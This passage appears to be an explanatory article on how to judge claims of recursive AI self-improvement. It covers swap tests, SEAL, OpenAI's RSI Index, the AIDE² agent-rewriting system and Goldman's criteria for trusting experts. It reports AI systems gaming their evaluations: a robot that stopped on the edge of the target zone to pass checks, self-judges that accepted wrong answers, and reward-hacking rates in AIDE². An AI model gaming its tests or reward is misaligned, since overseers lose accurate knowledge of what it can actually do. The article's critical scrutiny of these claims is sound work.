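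The study covers only what papers report, so researchers may have run some of the missing tests without publishing them. It also leaves out companies' unpublished work.

### The swap test

An improver is whatever proposes changes to an AI system, such as a model or a program. Suppose an early improver raises a system's score from 40 to 50, and a later one raises it from 50 to 65. The later improver gained more, but it started from a different system, which may have been easier to improve. In a swap test, researchers give both improvers identical copies of the 50-point system and the same budget. If the early improver also raises the score to 65, the test provides no evidence that the later one is better.

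Comparing two different systems with the same score isn't a fair test of their improvers, because one system may be easier to improve than the other. A program that fails every test because of one missing bracket scores zero, and so does a program that makes no sense, but the missing bracket is much easier to fix. More runs of the ordinary kind, in which each version of a system is paired only with its own improver, don't solve the problem either. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that such runs can't show whether the improver made any difference.

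Of the 26 papers that claimed a better improver, 23 reported a related comparison, and the new method did better in 22 of them. Most of these comparisons tested something other than whether the new improver was better. Seven papers compared a run in which the improver changed with one in which it stayed fixed. This tests whether changing the improver helps over a whole run, but the two runs are soon working on different systems. Three others used the same starting system but didn't state that the budgets were equal.

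Some systems have passed the test. MetaRSI gave one copy of a system to the original improver, which added 4.9 points, and another copy to the updated improver, which added 7.2. STOP's improved improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, so a pass with one model may not hold for another. A separate survey also called *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that systems have improved how they produce later updates "in limited settings", but that nobody has established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

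### Seven questions to ask

A reader can turn these standards into plain questions. The examples come from Chen, Zhu and Zheng unless another source is named.

1. What changed? It could be the weights, the code around the model, the improver or the scoring. In 13 of the 90 papers, the loop improved something separate from the system that ran it.
2. Who scored it? In one experiment, a model's own judge passed 72% of its answers at first and 94% later, while the share that were exactly right stayed at 20%. Judges based on other families of models accepted many of the same errors.
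3. On what test? One coding agent rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided its changes, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two sets of new tasks. In a robotics experiment, changes kept passing their checks for 123 rounds, yet the robot never completed the task. It had learned to stop exactly on the edge of the zone that counted as reaching the target.
4. Compared with what, at equal cost? The original system might have done as well if it had simply made more attempts for the same money. Only 37% of the papers included a comparison with a matched budget.
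5. How often did they repeat it? In 73% of the papers, the researchers ran the loop once or didn't say how often they ran it. In one project that retested 23 of its best versions, 19 had scored higher the first time than they did on average later.
6. What did they withhold? Useful details include failed runs, the test tasks and any human help. The robotics researchers disclosed that people had repaired the system about twice for every change it accepted.
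7. Who gains from the claim? In a press release published by Amazon (2026), the head of a company called Recursive said its advantage "will compound" as its research loops run. The release announced a $410 million computing deal.

An interest in the answer doesn't make a claim false, but it is a reason to look harder at the other six answers.

### SEAL, a model that writes its own study notes

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method developed at MIT. In the main experiment, a model with 7 billion weights reads a short passage and lists its implications. A program trains the model on the passage and the list, then tests it with questions about the passage without showing it the text.

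The researchers also trained the model to write better notes. In each of two rounds, the model wrote five sets of notes for each of 50 passages. For each passage, they kept the set that led to the best answers and trained the model to write notes like it. This method resembles STaR, except that it selects training material by its effect on the model.

They tested the result on 974 questions about 200 passages that had played no part in this training.

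| What the model trained on | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before the two rounds | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after the two rounds | 47.0% |

This is good evidence of a better product but weak evidence that the small model writes better notes than GPT-4.1, because a lead of 0.7 points is about seven questions out of 974. The lead was larger when the model learned all 200 passages together (43.8% against 39.4%), but in that test its notes already scored 41.0% before the two rounds, ahead of GPT-4.1's.

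The question about equal cost is more informative. When the researchers asked the untrained model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, instead of listing its implications, it reached 49.4%. This change of wording improved the score more than two rounds of training, each of which took about six hours on two expensive chips. Training after the change raised the score further, to 55.6%. Zweiger and colleagues write that training added roughly 6 to 11 points in every case, but a reader who subtracts the scores in their table will find a gain of only 2.5 points for one of the five wordings.

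SEAL also comes close to showing that a model got better at improving models, since it learned to write more useful notes. But in the method as described, the same model writes the notes and learns from them, so it may also have become easier to teach. A swap test would check this by having the original and the trained model write notes for identical copies of one model. The results show no sign that the improvements compound. Further rounds brought smaller gains, and when the model learned several passages one after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

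In a second experiment, the model chose its own training settings for solving visual puzzles and achieved the often-quoted success rate of 72.5%. The test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings. The model made five attempts at each, so 72.5% means 29 successes out of 40. With settings chosen by people, the model solved all eight.

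The Decoder reported that SEAL lets models improve themselves "without outside help". But in the main experiment, people had written the passages, questions and correct answers, and GPT-4.1 graded the model's answers. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a SEAL model can choose only training data and settings, while the procedure that turns them into new weights stays fixed.

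### OpenAI's self-improvement index

OpenAI published an "RSI Index", short for recursive self-improvement, when it released the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026. Its launch page, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), lists a score of 57.9% for the flagship model, Sol, compared with 41.7% for the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes the index as a set of tests based on real AI research, such as finding faults in research systems, speeding up the small programs that run on AI chips, and improving another model. The page lists four scores next to the index.

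| Test | GPT-5.5 | Luna (smallest) | Terra (middle) | Sol (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging research systems | 50.0% | 50.8% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| KernelGen (programs for AI chips) | 29.3% | 22.4% | 49.2% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT | 2.65% | 1.66% | 14.5% | 9.69% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 38.8% | 29.6% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| RSI Index | 41.7% | 41.9% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

Sol's four scores average about 47%, so the index isn't a simple average. Luna scores well below GPT-5.5 on two tests, slightly below it on a third and only 0.8 points above it on the fourth, yet it has the higher index. No weighted average of the four scores gives the published index for all four models, so OpenAI must have included other tests or converted the scores. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), an explainer on a Chinese technology site, notes that OpenAI hasn't published the full tasks, the weights or the formula, and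 warns against reading 57.9% as a pass rate or as the share of the way to recursive self-improvement.

Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on all four listed tests, which suggests that it is better at several kinds of AI research work. But no system in the table improved itself. The index compares finished models on set tasks, so it can't show that gains repeat or compound, or that Sol would design a better successor than GPT-5.5 would. The Decoder explained the index using the stricter definition of recursive self-improvement, which the index doesn't measure.

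OpenAI also wrote that Sol was speeding up its research "across the board". The page cites usage figures as support. For example, the share of research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. The company acknowledges that such figures don't by themselves measure research progress.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety document released the same day, states that none of the three models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Both statements can be true, since a model can improve a lot and still fall short of a threshold. But someone who read only the launch page could get a much stronger impression of the models' abilities.

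### AIDE², an agent that rewrites another agent

Weco, a start-up that makes AI research agents, announced AIDE² in July 2026. Srikanth and colleagues published the full paper in September. In AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, which then works on practice tasks. A program scores the inner agent's results on data that the inner agent can't see, and keeps a rewrite only if its score beats the best so far. Every version gets the same budget for each task.

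In the eight-day run, the program accepted seven of 99 rewrites, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Seven acceptances are weak evidence of improvement, because luck alone would produce about four on average, by Chen, Zhu and Zheng's calculation described earlier. Two other complete runs accepted only two and four rewrites. One accepted version also fixed a scoring script that had marked every case in a task as failed whenever one case failed. The fix was sensible, but it may have raised later scores without making the agent better at research.

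The four outside benchmarks are much better evidence, because they had no influence on which rewrites the program kept. The figures after ± are standard errors, a measure of how far an average might be off by chance.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
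| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

The final agent clearly improved on the starting agent. It beat the engineers' agent by a wide margin in the programming contests and probably in weather forecasting, where the engineers' agent's results varied widely over three runs. On the other two benchmarks, the differences could easily be due to chance. AIDE² therefore gives strong evidence of a better agent but weaker evidence that its gains repeat, because the outside results come only from the first run.

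*Welcome to July 15, 2026*, an issue of the newsletter The Innermost Loop, announced that AIDE² had beaten two years of hand-tuning in eight days. It left out that the engineers' own agent did the rewriting, so the eight days built on their two years of work. The newsletter also reported that the rate of reward hacking fell from 63% to 34%, whereas the September paper gives 55% and 32%. The engineers' agent had a rate of 39%. In a test of 38 cases, this means it cheated in about 15 and the final agent in about 12, a difference too small to show which agent cheats less.

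Weco claimed less than the newsletter did. It claimed only level 1 on its scale from 0 to 3, which a Chinese blogger describes (卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*). At level 1, self-improvement is more cost-effective than development by people. At level 2, the improved agent is also a better improver, and at level 3, progress keeps accelerating on the same budget. Weco's swap test ended in a near tie. The rewritten agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps and the engineers' agent after about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues didn't treat the faster start as proof of a better improver.

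Even level 1 is hard for outsiders to confirm. Each version had the same budget, which makes the agents comparable but doesn't show whether the whole eight-day search cost less than paying engineers for the same gain. All five authors work for Weco, so an independent team would have to repeat the experiment to settle the question.

### When experts disagree

These questions work when researchers have published an experiment, but they help less when two specialists look at the same evidence and disagree about what will happen next. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a non-expert choosing between rival experts look at their arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and at whether other experts agree with them.

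Some disagreements are about what a term means. OpenAI has written that it sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. In Der Spiegel (2026), a researcher named Yang says that current work isn't yet genuine recursive self-improvement, partly because people still decide which code the AI should improve. Both could be right if OpenAI uses the term more loosely than Yang does. It helps to ask both sides which experiment would count as recursive self-improvement before comparing their reasons.

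Non-experts often can't judge a technical argument directly, but Goldman thought they could still notice who answers objections and who ignores them. That works in an open debate, but in AI, an employee may have a good answer that a confidentiality agreement prevents them from giving, and an outsider may argue fluently without having seen the data. For example, because Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, neither METR's supporters nor its critics can make their full case.

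Counting experts is useful only if they reached their views independently. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so their agreement adds no evidence, even if there are a thousand of them. AI researchers are more independent than that, but many work at the same few companies, share colleagues and rely on the same published results. Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people who have different data or would have preferred another answer.

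An expert's credentials may not cover the subject in dispute. Someone who has trained large models for years is qualified to explain why a training run collapsed, but that experience doesn't show that they can predict how fast research will speed up, which also depends on economics and the supply of chips. The people with the most relevant experience also tend to work for the companies whose progress is in dispute, so excluding everyone with a stake would exclude much of the knowledge.

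A speaker's interests are hard to use as a test of a claim, because people on every side of the debate can have them. A company can attract investors by claiming fast progress, a safety organisation can attract donors by warning of it, and a sceptical writer can attract readers by denying it. One company can also have conflicting interests. A high RSI Index helps OpenAI sell a model, but OpenAI avoids extra safeguards if the model stays below the company's "High" threshold. The most informative statements are those that go against the speaker's interests, such as Weco's report that its swap test was inconclusive. That admission is a reason to trust the result more, but it can also lead readers to trust Weco's other claims.

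Goldman put particular weight on track records, because a non-expert can often check a prediction without understanding how the expert made it. Anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted. Some AI forecasts, such as a benchmark score by a certain date, are almost as easy to check. Others are hard to judge even afterwards. Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of a speed-up of at most 1.3 times looks too low compared with METR's estimate for Anthropic, but METR's uncertainty range goes down to about 1.3, so he may have been nearly right.

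Nobody has a track record of forecasting compounding self-improvement, because nobody has yet observed it. A good record of forecasting benchmark scores is some evidence of judgment, but those forecasts mostly extend existing trends, and specialists here disagree about whether the trend will change. A non-expert can ask each specialist for a prediction with a number, a date and a published measurement that would prove it wrong. For example, "the advantage will compound" includes none of these, but a specialist could restate it as "by the end of 2027, a later agent will beat an earlier one in ten swap tests with equal budgets."
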